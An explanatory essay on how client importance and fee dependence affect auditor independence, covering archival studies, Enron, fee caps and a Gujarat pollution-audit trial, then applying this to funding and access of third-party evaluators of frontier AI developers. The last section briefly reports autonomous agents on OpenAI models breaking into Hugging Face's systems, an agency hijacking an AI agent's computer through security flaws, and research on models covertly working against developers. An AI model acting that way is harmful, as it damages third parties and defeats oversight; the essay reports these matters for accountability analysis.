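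In 2001, none of these shares was significantly linked to going-concern opinions. In 2003, companies that supplied a larger share of their office's audit fees or total fees were more likely to receive one. Li concluded that the results should ease concerns about important clients. The results also seem to support the idea that auditors became stricter because the Act made leniency riskier for them.

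But the effect didn't last. Zhang reproduced both of Li's results with Li's data and then extended the test to 2007. The positive link reappeared only in 2006, and only for total fees. Even the 2003 result disappeared when Zhang controlled for more company characteristics, including age, share riskiness and estimated chance of bankruptcy. Kao, Li and Zhang (2014), in *Did SOX influence the association between fee dependence and auditors' propensity ...?*, later extended the data to 2011 and found little link after 2003. They attributed the 2003 result to a temporary reaction to public scrutiny of auditors.

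That reading is plausible. The Act was still in force in 2004, so if its penalties had caused the change, the effect should have continued. Zhang also cites Fargher and Jiang's finding that Australian auditors were more likely to warn about companies in financial trouble in 2003, but not in 2004 or 2005. The American law did not directly affect those companies, but their auditors had also watched Enron and Arthur Andersen collapse. China's stricter period, 2001 to 2004, overlaps with the same scandals, so part of the improvement there may also have been temporary.

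Zhang also looked for an effect among the clients that the Act should have affected most: companies that had bought a lot of non-audit services, companies with a high risk of lawsuits, and companies with both. The data covered 777 distressed companies, with 1,043 yearly observations from before the Act and 1,794 from after it. Zhang found no link between fee dependence and going-concern opinions in any group in either period. The rate of first-time warnings fell only from 3.6% to 3.5%.

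This is weaker evidence of no effect than the number of observations suggests. Auditors issued only 38 first-time warnings in the earlier period. Zhang also included only companies that appeared both before and after the Act, which leaves out any that collapsed in between, for which an early warning would have been especially useful.

A 1995 US law made it harder for investors to sue auditors, which lets researchers test the effect of lower legal risk. Geiger and Raghunandan, whose work Zhang reviews, found that auditors were less likely to issue going-concern opinions to distressed companies in 1996–97 and 1999–2000 than in 1992–93. This supports the view that auditors respond to legal risk, but the finding covers distressed companies in general. If fear of lawsuits explains why auditors are stricter with important clients, going-concern opinions should have fallen most for those clients.

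### Clients that matter to one partner

A partner who loses an important client can lose more than a share of this year's pay. Chi and colleagues (2012) listed job security, promotion and influence within the firm among the private benefits of keeping an important client, according to Krishnan and Hossain (2017), in *Do Audit Partners Succumb to Pressure from Important Clients?*

The partner in charge signs each Australian audit report, so researchers can identify each partner's listed clients. *Client Importance and Audit Quality at the Individual Audit Partner, Office, and Firm Levels* (Hossain, Coulton and Wang, 2023) measures a client's importance by dividing its audit fee by its partner's total audit fees. The measure excludes non-audit fees because partners could not be paid directly for non-audit work their firm did for an audit client. The study covered 2,939 listed companies from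 2003 to 2017, with about 29,000 yearly observations, according to UNSW BusinessThink's *Does client 'importance' affect audit partner independence?*

Coulton took the smaller accruals and more frequent going-concern opinions among partners' important clients as evidence that partners do not give in to those clients. But he told UNSW BusinessThink that the measures of audit quality were noisy and that the data left out partners' private clients. A partner with one listed client and 20 private ones would therefore appear in the data to depend entirely on the listed one.

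Krishnan and Hossain had reached a similar result with Australian data from 2003 to 2015, using between 11,565 and 17,245 observations depending on the test. They compared each company with itself in other years, which removes lasting differences between large and small companies. When they included both a client's share of the partner's fees and its share of the office's fees, only the partner share was significantly linked to accruals and going-concern opinions. An effect of client importance therefore seems more likely to appear at the partner level than at the office level.

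Even comparing the same company over time can mislead about whether a client's importance affects its audit. Suppose a company pays its auditor $200,000 a year and the partner's other clients pay $800,000, so the company supplies 20% of the partner's fees. The company then gets into financial trouble, and the extra audit work raises its fee to $300,000, or about 27% of the total. If the partner also issues a going-concern opinion that year, the data will show a more important client receiving a stricter audit, although the financial trouble caused both changes. Krishnan and Hossain controlled for financial distress, but their controls could easily miss something the auditor knew.

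Their other tests were less favourable to auditors. Important clients' earnings were no more persistent than other clients', meaning that one year's profit was no better a guide to the next year's. In a small part of the sample, important clients were more likely to meet or just beat an earnings target, a common sign of managed profits. Companies with a high ratio of non-audit fees had larger accruals and fewer going-concern opinions. Hossain, Coulton and Wang, however, concluded that higher non-audit fees did not harm independence. The two studies used data from the same country and mostly the same years, so their disagreement suggests that results on non-audit fees depend on the method.

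In Taiwanese data from 1990 to 2009, Chi and colleagues found that partners outside the largest international firms compromised their independence for important clients, while partners in the largest firms did not. The pattern was similar for accruals, modified opinions and earnings targets. This fits DeAngelo's theory that a larger firm has more to lose, though large firms may also supervise their partners more closely.

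Songsheng Chen, Zheng Li and Wuchun Chi, in *Client importance and audit quality: evidence from China*, measured audit quality by the adjustments auditors make to a company's accounts before publication, which outsiders normally can't see. They found lower audit quality among clients that mattered more to the partner. Most disputes end before the accounts appear, so these adjustments reflect the negotiation more directly than published opinions do. But a large company with good accountants may need fewer corrections, so we can't tell from a low number of adjustments whether the auditor overlooked errors or there were none.

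Evidence on personal ties also comes from Chinese companies that follow their audit partner to a new firm. Some choose to follow, while others move only because regulators have punished the old firm. Su and Wu (2016), in *Client Following Former Audit Partners and Audit Quality*, studied such moves from 2001 to 2013. Partners were less likely to issue modified reports to companies that chose to follow them than to those forced to move. They were also more lenient with the voluntary followers than the new firm was in its other audits that year. The partner may have been protecting a valuable client, or the company may have followed because it already knew the partner was lenient, and either would threaten independence.

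In a 2017 review that Krishnan and Hossain quote, Lennox and Wu called the partner-level evidence on client importance "inconclusive". Later work has done little to resolve this. Hardies, Hossain and Chapple (2021), in *Archival research on audit partners*, found that client importance and industry specialisation had the biggest impact of the partner characteristics they examined. They also warned that studying one characteristic at a time can mislead. For example, a partner with one dominant client may also specialise in that client's industry, and a strict audit could result from that expertise.

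### Fees from connected clients

A single large client brings the auditor both more income and more legal risk, so it is hard to tell how the auditor responds to each. In *The Effect of Networked Clients' Economic Importance on Audit Quality*, Hossain, Monroe and colleagues (2016) partly separated the two by studying Australian companies that shared both an audit partner and an audit committee member.

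Suppose Company A pays $200,000 of an audit partner's $2 million in yearly fees. One member of its audit committee also sits on the audit committees of two other companies, which together pay the same partner $800,000. Company A accounts for only 10% of the partner's fees, but a dispute that angers the shared committee member could put 50% of them at risk.

The fees from the other two companies give the partner more reason to avoid a dispute with Company A, but they don't make Company A larger or increase the losses its investors could sue over. If the partner is sued over Company A's audit, the other companies won't necessarily sue as well. In the inequality for DeAngelo's bond, the connection raises the auditor's potential loss from being strict much more than it raises the penalty for being lenient.

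Audit partners who depended more on fees from connected companies were less likely to issue first-time going-concern opinions, and their clients had larger discretionary accruals. The results held when the researchers matched connected companies with unconnected ones that were similarly likely to have connections.

These results are therefore compatible with the favourable Australian findings on individual clients. A partner may be stricter with a large client because its failure would be so damaging, yet more lenient when much of the income at risk comes from other companies. Audits became worse when the extra income came without most of the extra risk, which makes fear of legal and reputational losses a more convincing explanation for strict audits of large clients.

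Friendship could explain part of the result. A partner and a committee member who work together at three companies may trust each other too readily, and three companies will usually also pay more in fees than one. The person these companies share sits on the audit committee, which US and Australian rules treat as a protection for the auditor.

### Future fees and going-concern opinions

Blay and Geiger (2013), in *Auditor Fees and Auditor Independence*, compared auditors' going-concern opinions with the fees the same clients later paid them. Hossain, Monroe and colleagues list the result as a negative association, meaning that auditors were less likely to issue these warnings to clients that went on to pay them more.

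A going-concern opinion can reduce a client's later audit fees. Suppose two companies are in equal trouble and each pays $400,000 for its audit. The auditor issues a going-concern opinion on one of them, its bank withdraws a loan, and it has to sell half its business. Its next audit costs $250,000. The other company gets no such opinion and still pays $400,000. In the data, clients with higher later fees would have fewer going-concern opinions, even if the auditor never thought about those fees.

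Researchers can avoid part of this problem by studying companies that went bankrupt, since a warning would have been useful for all of them. *Auditor Fees and Going-Concern Reporting Decisions on Bankrupt Companies* examined 203 such companies from 2002 to 2013 and found no significant relationship between non-audit fees and the likelihood of a warning. This finding is some evidence against leniency, but it concerns a different kind of fee. The study also leaves out companies that survived after their auditor gave no warning.

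### Enron and Andersen's Houston office

Enron, a Houston energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001, weeks after it cut its reported profits for 1997 to 2000 by almost $600 million. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned roughly $52 million from Enron in 2000, less than 0.6% of the firm's worldwide revenue of about $9.3 billion.

Enron was the Houston office's largest client and mattered far more to that office than to the whole firm. Even if the office had earned $200 million a year, Enron would have supplied about a quarter of that. In the simplest version of DeAngelo's bond, a 0.6% chance of exposure would deter the whole firm from being lenient, but deterring the office would take a chance of about 33%.

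According to internal Andersen documents that congressional investigators released in 2002, senior partners met in February 2001 to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client. They thought its fees could reach $100 million a year, and they decided to keep it.

Andersen also had a Professional Standards Group, a team of specialists who advised on difficult accounting questions. One of them, Carl Bass, objected to the way Enron accounted for several deals with outside partnerships. The partners responsible for Enron overruled him, which Andersen's rules allowed. Enron's managers complained about Bass, and in March 2001 Andersen took him off Enron work.

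One possible reason for stricter audits of important clients is that the audit firm reviews them more closely, and Andersen had this kind of internal review for Enron. Bass found the problems, and his objections reached the partners who had to decide. But those partners could overrule him, and they had the most to lose if Enron left. An internal reviewer can protect independence only if the partners who serve the client can't dismiss the reviewer's objections.

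Andersen then lost far more than Enron's fees. Its clients left, a jury convicted it in June 2002 of obstructing justice by destroying documents, and it stopped auditing listed companies that summer. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. Krishnan and Hossain cite Ray Ball's view that Andersen's end shows how large the effects of reputation can be, though the risk of such a loss had not deterred the Houston partners. The criminal case also makes it hard to say how much of the loss came from reputation alone, because companies had another reason to leave an auditor that might not survive.

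### Single cases and average effects

The Enron case shows that a large audit firm can give way to an important client despite having thousands of others. The Commission on Auditors' Responsibilities noted in 1978 that Equity Funding, a company at the centre of an earlier fraud, had supplied more than 40% of its auditor's fees. These cases can't show how often dependent auditors give way, because investigators study failed companies and nobody has a comparable record of auditors who quietly made a large client correct its accounts.

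Zhang lists 29 companies, including Enron, in accounting scandals that involved the five largest audit firms between 2000 and 2002. Reynolds and Francis started with 6,747 clients of the largest firms. If the number of clients was similar a few years later, the 29 companies were about 0.4% of the total. Fee dependence did not necessarily cause all of those scandals.

Researchers who measure average effects can easily miss something so rare. Suppose one important client in 200 inflates its accruals by 20% of its assets with its auditor's help, and the other 199 behave normally. The average for important clients rises by only 0.1% of assets. The average size of discretionary accruals in Reynolds and Francis's sample was 8.7% of assets, so no researcher would notice the difference.

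The usual tests might also have missed Enron. Most going-concern studies include only companies with losses or negative cash flow, but Enron reported a profit of almost $1 billion for 2000 and operating cash flow of almost $5 billion. Its total accruals were therefore negative, which is the opposite of what researchers expect from a company that inflates its profits.

An average effect near zero can also come from two large effects that cancel out. Suppose auditors would normally issue going-concern opinions to 10% of a group of distressed companies. They fear investor lawsuits over half of their important clients in this group and issue the opinions to 15% of those companies. They feel safe with the other half and issue them to only 5%. The average for important clients is still 10%, so a study would find no effect of client importance. But investors in the second half would get warnings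 at half the normal rate, and the stricter audits of other companies wouldn't help them.

Some evidence suggests that auditors treat important clients differently in different settings. The Chinese results changed direction after 2000, and the Taiwanese results depended on the type of audit firm. *Secrecy culture, client importance, and auditor reporting behavior* (Lam, Mo and Rahman, 2024) covers 33 countries from 1995 to 2018. In countries with a strong culture of secrecy, the largest audit firms were more likely to issue modified opinions to their important clients than to their other clients. The evidence for smaller audit firms was weaker or absent. The study measured importance by clients' relative size, so it can't separate the effect of fees from the greater legal risk that comes with a large company.

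Researchers can look for opposite effects by testing groups of clients separately, but each group then contains fewer of the events being studied. Zhang divided clients by both non-audit fees and risk of lawsuits, so the 38 first-time warnings from before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act averaged fewer than ten per group. That is too few to rule out a substantial effect in any group.

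## Fee caps and payment by someone other than the client

Regulators can't tell in advance which important clients will get a lenient audit, so they look for rules that cover all of them. A fee cap limits the share of an auditor's income that may come from one client. The client still chooses and pays its auditor, but the auditor loses less if the client leaves. The alternative is for someone else to choose and pay the auditor, so that the client can't punish an unwelcome report by switching auditors.

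These remedies change different parts of the inequality for DeAngelo's bond. A cap reduces one client's quasi-rents relative to those of the others. Taking the choice of auditor away from the company reduces d, the amount by which giving way to the client raises the auditor's chance of keeping it. If d is zero, the auditor has no future fees to gain from leniency, however much of its income comes from that company. Accounting regulators have mostly chosen caps, but the best experimental evidence, which comes from pollution audits, is on changing who selects and pays the auditor.

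### The limits and what happens above them

The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) writes an ethics code for accountants around the world. Its strictest rules cover public-interest clients, which are mainly listed companies, banks and insurers. Under IESBA's *Revisions to the Fee-related Provisions of the Code* (2021), an audit firm that gets more than 15% of its fees from such a client for two years in a row must consider an outside review of the second audit before issuing its opinion. After five years above 15%, it must give up the client unless there is a compelling public-interest reason to stay, such as a lack of other suitable auditors, and a regulator or professional body agrees. The five-year rule was still in the code in March 2024, when South Africa's audit regulator, the IRBA, included it in its *Summary of Prohibitions in the IESBA Code Applicable to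 Audits of PIEs* (2024).

Regulation 537/2014 of the European Union also uses 15%, but gives the company's audit committee more say in the decision. The UK limits are lower, and the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates British auditors, requires them to resign above a certain share. The table's UK figures come from the draft standard that the FRC (2023) published for consultation. The final version, in force since December 2024, kept the limits of 10% and 15%, according to *Elevating ethical standards*, guidance from ICAEW, a British professional body for accountants.

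| Rules and type of client | Share of the auditor's fees | Period | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| International code, public-interest | Over 15% | Two years in a row | Consider an outside review before the opinion, and arrange one if it would help |
| | Over 15% | Five years in a row | Leave, with a public-interest exception |
| International code, other clients | Over 30% | Five years in a row | Consider an outside review before or after the opinion; no duty to leave |
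| EU, public-interest | Over 15% | Three years in a row | Tell the audit committee, which considers an outside review |
| | Still over 15% | After those three years | Committee decides whether the auditor may stay, for two more years at most |
| UK, public-interest or listed | 5% to 10% | Expected regularly | Tell the audit committee and discuss safeguards |
| | Over 10% | Expected regularly | Resign or not stand for reappointment |
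| UK, other clients | 10% to 15% | Expected regularly | Outside review before the report |
| | Over 15% | Expected regularly | Resign or not stand for reappointment |

In its final standard, the FRC (2024) also tightened the rule for clients with a single controlling party. If one investor personally owns three unlisted companies that each supply 6% of an audit firm's income, the firm now has to count them together and, at 18%, resign. This partly addresses the problem of connected clients, but it would not cover the Australian companies that shared only an audit partner and an audit committee member, because they did not necessarily have the same owner.

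The EU also caps what auditors can charge for non-audit services. Once an auditor has sold these services to a public-interest client for three years in a row, its fees for them may not exceed 70% of the client's average audit fee over those years. A client that paid €1 million, €1.1 million and €1.2 million for its last three audits could then buy up to €770,000 of permitted services from its auditor. Services that the law requires don't count towards the cap, and member states may let a regulator grant exemptions for up to two years.

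The 70% cap has the same weakness as the fee ratio. In the earlier comparison, it would restrict Company A but not Company B, even though Company B was far more important to their auditor. IESBA considered a cap of this kind but decided that one number would not suit every country (*Basis for Conclusions*, 2021). IESBA was also restricting the services themselves in a separate project.

The main US rules for listed companies set no fixed limit on one client's share of an auditor's income. They rely on bans on certain services, fee disclosure, the audit committee's control over the appointment, and the SEC's general test of what a reasonable investor would conclude. But SEC Commissioner Steven Wallman wrote in 1996 that there would be concerns where "an office or partner was receiving a material percentage of revenues" from one client or group of clients (quoted in *Does Size Matter?*).

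### What a 15% share means for the auditor's incentives

In the simplest version, the bond is the only deterrent, and it works only if the chance of exposure is above s/(1 − s), where s is the client's share of the auditor's quasi-rents. If quasi-rents are proportional to fees, the minimum for a client at the 15% limit is 0.15/0.85, or about 18%.

The next table compares the percentages in the rules. The last column adds lawsuits and fines worth 20 times the client's quasi-rents.

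| Client's share | Chance of exposure needed without penalties | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.3% | 2.6% |
| 10% | 11.1% | 3.4% |
| 15% | 17.6% | 3.9% |
| 30% | 42.9% | 4.5% |

Lowering a fee cap from 30% to 10% makes leniency much less attractive when there are no penalties, but makes little difference when penalties are heavy, because the auditor already has more to fear from courts and regulators than from losing its other clients. Caps should therefore be most useful where enforcement is weak.

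A regulator could use the formula to set a cap based on the chance of exposure. If that chance is p, the highest safe share is p/(1 + p). The earlier rough guess of 5% would give a cap of just under 5%, about the level at which British auditors of listed companies have to start discussing safeguards.

Even a regulator that knew the chance of exposure would have trouble setting a fee cap, because the rules are based on fees instead of quasi-rents. Suppose a client pays 15% of a firm's fees, and the firm earns quasi-rents of 10% on that client's fees but 5% on everyone else's. The client then supplies about 26% of the firm's quasi-rents, and the chance of exposure needed to protect the firm's independence is 35%, compared with 18% if quasi-rents were proportional to fees.

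### How regulators chose the numbers

IESBA set its limits without a calculation like this. It kept the 15% limit for public-interest clients because it knew of no specific evidence that called for a change. For the 30% limit for other clients, its research provided "no empirical evidence as to what it should be". It chose a looser rule for these other clients because the public has less at stake in them, and because new audit firms need time to find more business. Some respondents thought 30% was too high, since it could suggest that any lower share was harmless. Others questioned whether the rule needed an exact number.

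A theoretical cap would also require figures that regulators don't have, including each client's quasi-rents and how much business an auditor would lose after a scandal. A cap set at a fixed share of fees is crude, but auditors can calculate it and regulators can check it.

The archival studies described earlier offer little guidance on where to set the limit. They mostly treat a client's share of fees as a continuous scale, so they don't show whether audits become more lenient around 10% or 15%. Comparing clients just below a limit with clients just above it would be more direct, but auditors can adjust their fees to stay below it. For example, a firm that badly wants to keep a client could sell it less consulting to stay under 15%. The group just below the limit would then include many of the clients that auditors most wanted to keep.

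*Does Size Matter?* reports that Australia had a 15% rule of thumb for individual offices by 2000. If offices were already following it, the Australian studies may include few cases of extreme dependence. Their finding that dependent auditors were no more lenient would then be partly a result of the rule, and would not show that the rule is unnecessary.

### Which audit firms the caps affect

The international and EU limits are a share of the whole firm's income. A firm with $2 million in fees reaches 15% with a client that pays $300,000, but a firm with $2 billion in fees would need a client that pays $300 million. Enron supplied less than 0.6% of Arthur Andersen's revenue, so none of these caps would have affected Andersen's work for Enron.

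The UK rule better reflects the incentives of the people who do the audit. If partners don't share profits across the whole firm, it compares the client's fees with the fee income of the part of the firm that determines the audit partner's profit share. Such a rule would probably have covered Enron if Andersen had paid its Houston partners out of Houston's profits, but not if all its partners had shared one pool.

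IESBA recognises that a client can also be important to one office or partner, but sets no fee percentage at that level. It suggests that someone outside the audit team review the work, and that the client's fees not significantly influence the partner's pay. IESBA's staff considered dependence at this level a much smaller threat than dependence across the whole firm. This view is hard to reconcile with the Enron case, or with the Chinese evidence that, before 2001, individual auditors were more lenient with important clients.

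In practice the caps mainly restrict small audit firms. They may be most useful there, since Zhang found signs of leniency in the US mainly among the smallest firms. But the caps also reduce a large company's choice of auditor. A listed British company that pays £5 million a year needs an auditor with at least £50 million of income. If few firms are that big, switching becomes harder, which in DeAngelo's model raises the incumbent's quasi-rent. Respondents warned IESBA that companies in small markets or specialised industries might struggle to find another auditor with the right expertise.

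The outside review is meant to protect the audit while the firm remains dependent. Several respondents told IESBA that reviewers could be expensive and hard to find before the reporting deadline, especially for small firms. The reviewer must be from outside the firm but can belong to another firm in the same international network, and may then be reluctant to upset a client that the network values.

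### A trial with pollution auditors in Gujarat

IESBA accepts that independence is inherently threatened when a company pays its own auditor, but it did not try to change that arrangement. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India, where highly polluting plants have had to submit yearly environmental audits since 1996. The plants in the study normally chose and paid private auditors, who were supposed to visit three times a year and measure air and wastewater pollution.

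Many of these audits were too cheap to be genuine, and some auditors were evidently submitting readings they had never taken. Plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200. Plants that reported paying for an audit under the existing system paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000.

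The existing rules limited dependence to some extent. Each audit team could work for up to 15 plants a year, so a team with 15 plants paying equal fees would get less than 7% of its income from each. An audit firm could work for the same plant for only three years in a row. Three former SEC chairmen had argued for compulsory changes of auditor in the US, but Congress left this out of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. In Gujarat, the regulator could also withdraw the certificate of an auditor that filed false reports.

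These protections did not stop false reporting, and a lower cap would probably not have stopped it either. In DeAngelo's theory, an auditor known for leniency loses other clients, but plants in Gujarat wanted a favourable report at a low price, so that reputation could attract them.

The trial covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat during the audit years 2009 and 2010. The researchers used random assignment to put 233 of them under a new system and leave 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

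- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the average cost of an audit and leave a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. The auditors knew this could happen, but the visits were unannounced.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

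Accounting rules ban audit fees that depend on the result, because a company could use them to buy a favourable opinion. The Gujarat bonuses avoided that problem because they rewarded auditors whose readings matched another measurement, whether or not the plant was within the legal limit.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system, without telling the auditors. This let the researchers compare auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups.

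Under the old system, 29% of the audit readings falsely showed that a plant met the pollution standard. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they would look more believable than very low ones. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or 80%, to about 6%.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in 2010. The improvement held when the researchers compared each auditor's work under the two systems, so more honest auditors joining the new system can't explain it. Around 30% of plants submitted no audit report in a typical year, but this rate did not differ significantly between the groups.

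An independent survey about six months after the last audit visits also found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. They faced the greatest risk from accurate reports because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

### How much depends on who pays

The trial shows that the new system worked, but not how much of the improvement came from changing the payer, because every plant in the treatment group got the same package of changes. Random assignment and central payment kept auditors from winning more work by pleasing the plant. The back-checks raised the chance that false readings would be exposed. The higher fee let auditors afford to take the readings at all, which helps them discover problems more than it makes them independent.

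Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts reinforced one another. If plants had kept the right to choose, back-checks alone would have been a weak deterrent, because a lenient auditor would still have found work. Random assignment would not have been enough if the fee did not cover the audit's cost, and higher pay without checks would have left auditors free to take money from plants on the side. They also found signs that the second-year bonuses improved accuracy in their own right, though this evidence did not come from the random assignment.

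Higher profits probably explain little of the change. Doing the work properly cost an auditor an estimated 26,000 rupees more per audit, while average pay rose by only 21,000.

Isolating the effect of who pays the auditor would require a trial with more groups. Some plants could choose and pay their auditors while others were assigned auditors who were paid centrally, with back-checks for half the plants in each group. With 473 plants, each combination would have about 118, so smaller effects would be harder to detect. Even this design would not separate the effect of payment from that of selection. The distinction matters because central payment does little for independence if the company can still end the auditor's income by dismissing it.

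Credit ratings allow a closer comparison of payment arrangements, though not a randomised one. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, which compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the rated companies and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings was wider when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake. Any constant difference between the agencies' methods wouldn't explain why the gap grew with the business at stake.

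The Gujarat trial is much stronger causal evidence than the archival studies of audit fees. Plants in Gujarat were randomly assigned to the new system, whereas researchers in the archival studies had to adjust for other differences between important clients and the rest. The trial also included a second measurement of the same pollution, while researchers who study discretionary accruals have to estimate what honest accounts would have looked like. But the trial did not vary how much income an auditor got from one plant, so it can't replace the fee studies as a test of client importance.

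The trial's results may also not carry over fully to company accounts, and the researchers warn against assuming that they apply to other sectors. Back-checks would be less decisive in a financial audit, because a second accountant who reviews an estimate of bad debts may reasonably reach a different figure, whereas a college can measure the same chimney again ten days later. The trial also began in an unusually corrupt market, which left more room for improvement than there probably is among listed US companies.

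A permanent scheme would also need permanent funding. The researchers raised the funds for the trial, so plants under the new system did not pay for their audits. A levy on all plants could replace those funds without letting any plant choose its auditor, but somebody would have to run the scheme. CPA Australia, a professional body for accountants, told IESBA that dependence on fees can threaten independence even when a regulator pays them. An auditor that worked only for a central fund would get all its income from that fund, and managers who wanted to report few violations could send less work to strict auditors unless the assignments remained random.

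## Who pays and selects the evaluators of frontier AI developers

A frontier AI developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, usually chooses which third-party evaluators to invite and what to show them, and sometimes pays them. The field has no equivalent of the Gujarat trial's random assignment or central fund. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes the field as a few specialised private evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, and a few government agencies. Few developers take part, mostly by choice, although *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

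An auditor that loses a client loses income, but an evaluator can also lose access to the developer's models, which is harder to replace. For example, only OpenAI can let an outsider test an unreleased OpenAI model, so an evaluator may depend heavily on OpenAI even if it accepts no money from the company.

### Four sources of support

The arrangement closest to an ordinary audit is for the developer to pay the evaluator. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, generally charges the organisations it works for a fair market price. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) also rules out fees that depend on the result, and any other grants or investments from organisations Apollo evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in a developer must stay out of that developer's evaluation.

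The ban on other grants rules out income similar to the fees accounting firms earned by selling non-audit services to their audit clients. The ban on result-based fees offers more limited protection. In DeAngelo's theory, the temptation to favor a client comes from future income, and an evaluator on a fixed fee may still hope for another contract next year.

*Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes OpenAI's approach to outside assessment. According to a summary of OpenAI's terms by Stan Ventures, assessors receive either funding or subsidised computing, and the payment never depends on how favourable the results are. Epoch AI, a research group that builds tests for AI models, lists the organisations it works with in *Support Us*. It developed FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, in an engagement with OpenAI and has evaluated models for Google DeepMind.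 The list may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000.

Free access to models is the second source of support. Developers normally charge for each token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes, and an evaluator may need many tokens to test a model on long tasks. An organisation that receives them free can truthfully report that it takes no money from developers, even though the service is valuable. Suppose an evaluator spends $8 million of donations in a year and uses free tokens from one developer that would have cost $2 million. That developer supplies 20% of the evaluator's resources while providing none of its income.

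Philanthropy, the third source, separates the evaluator's income from the company it tests, but a donor can have strong views about AI or stop giving. Government budgets, the fourth source, fund the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A developer can't cut the salaries of these agencies' staff, but it can affect their access to its models. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), OpenAI describes its agreements with both agencies as voluntary.

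Voluntary access has nevertheless produced some unwelcome findings. CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI could take control of the computer about half the time by combining the flaws with another kind of attack. OpenAI published this result as an example of successful cooperation, so it is weak evidence of what would happen to a finding the company wanted to keep quiet.

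### What 75 system cards show

Developers usually describe the tests of a new model in a public report called a system card. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, traced every evaluation cited in 75 of these cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves. Outsiders ran the other 166 or so, about two per card.

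The same outside evaluators appeared in several developers' cards, and some had funding from developers they helped to evaluate. Money came repeatedly from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. Some concentration would occur even if funders and evaluators were paired at random, so the study compared the actual pattern with chance and found significantly more concentration.

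Because a few large donors dominate the field, separate evaluators may not be financially independent of one another. If one donor supplied half the income of three evaluators, its departure would weaken all three at once. This concentration doesn't show that funders influenced any result, since a few large donors will dominate any young field that few people pay for, whether or not they interfere.

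The study's figures also depend on what developers, evaluators and funders chose to disclose. A developer writes its own system card and could leave out an outside test. Free tokens are easier to overlook than a grant because they may never appear in a list of funders. The 68% is the share of evaluations that developers ran themselves. Their share of the work may differ a good deal, because the study counts a brief test the same as a long investigation.

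### METR's donors and its dependence on access

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI systems. METR says it relies on donations and has never accepted funding from AI companies. Its supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), foundations, individuals and AISI. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. It takes no payment for its risk assessments, but it uses "significant free tokens" from developers.

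METR used to accept some money from developers' employees. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in an earlier fundraising post that METR would take such gifts if they made up less than half of its funding and the donors were not senior decision-makers. According to its donation page, METR now rules out gifts "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees".

The old limit of 50% was loose because METR could have depended on employee donors for far more than the 15% that international accounting rules allow from one listed client. Employees give separately, but they often own shares in the company they work for and would all lose money if an assessment damaged it. In that respect they resemble the connected clients in the Australian audit studies. The new wording also covers gifts that an employee arranges through somebody else.

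Even with funding from donations, METR has to compete with the developers for staff. Barnes wrote that METR had to hire people who might otherwise work at AI companies, and that rising pay at those companies made this harder. An evaluator's employee may therefore have a personal reason to stay on good terms with a developer that might later hire them.

METR's dependence is easier to see in its work than in its accounts. METR lists 22 risk assessments up to September 2026. A developer cooperated in 19 of them, and all 19 involved OpenAI, Anthropic or both. OpenAI took part in 12 of the 19 (63%) and Anthropic in 10. The other three, which METR did without a company's involvement, covered DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download.

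These are shares of projects, so they aren't directly comparable with shares of fees. If OpenAI stopped cooperating, METR's donors could keep paying its staff, whereas an audit office that lost a client of that size might have to lay off staff. But OpenAI was the only developer that took part in nine of the 19 assessments, so METR could not have done those without it.

### The dispute over what evaluators can publish

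METR conducted its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it had neither a right nor a responsibility to tell outsiders what it found. DeAngelo defines audit quality as the probability that an auditor will both discover a problem and report it. Such tests could make discovery more likely, but they did little to increase the chance that anyone outside the company would hear of a problem.

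By 2026 METR was publishing much more, though developers still had to approve some of it. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI decided what non-public information METR could disclose. In June, METR (2026) stated at the top of its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the post.

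The largest investigation of this kind followed an attack in July 2026 in which autonomous agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, had planned to spend two days at OpenAI. Reuters reported that they spent six days there over three visits and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

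OpenAI redacted non-public information from the researchers' report. The researchers said they had also edited its structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but that nothing else important to their conclusions was missing. They added that their worry about discouraging developers from inviting outside evaluators after serious incidents had affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

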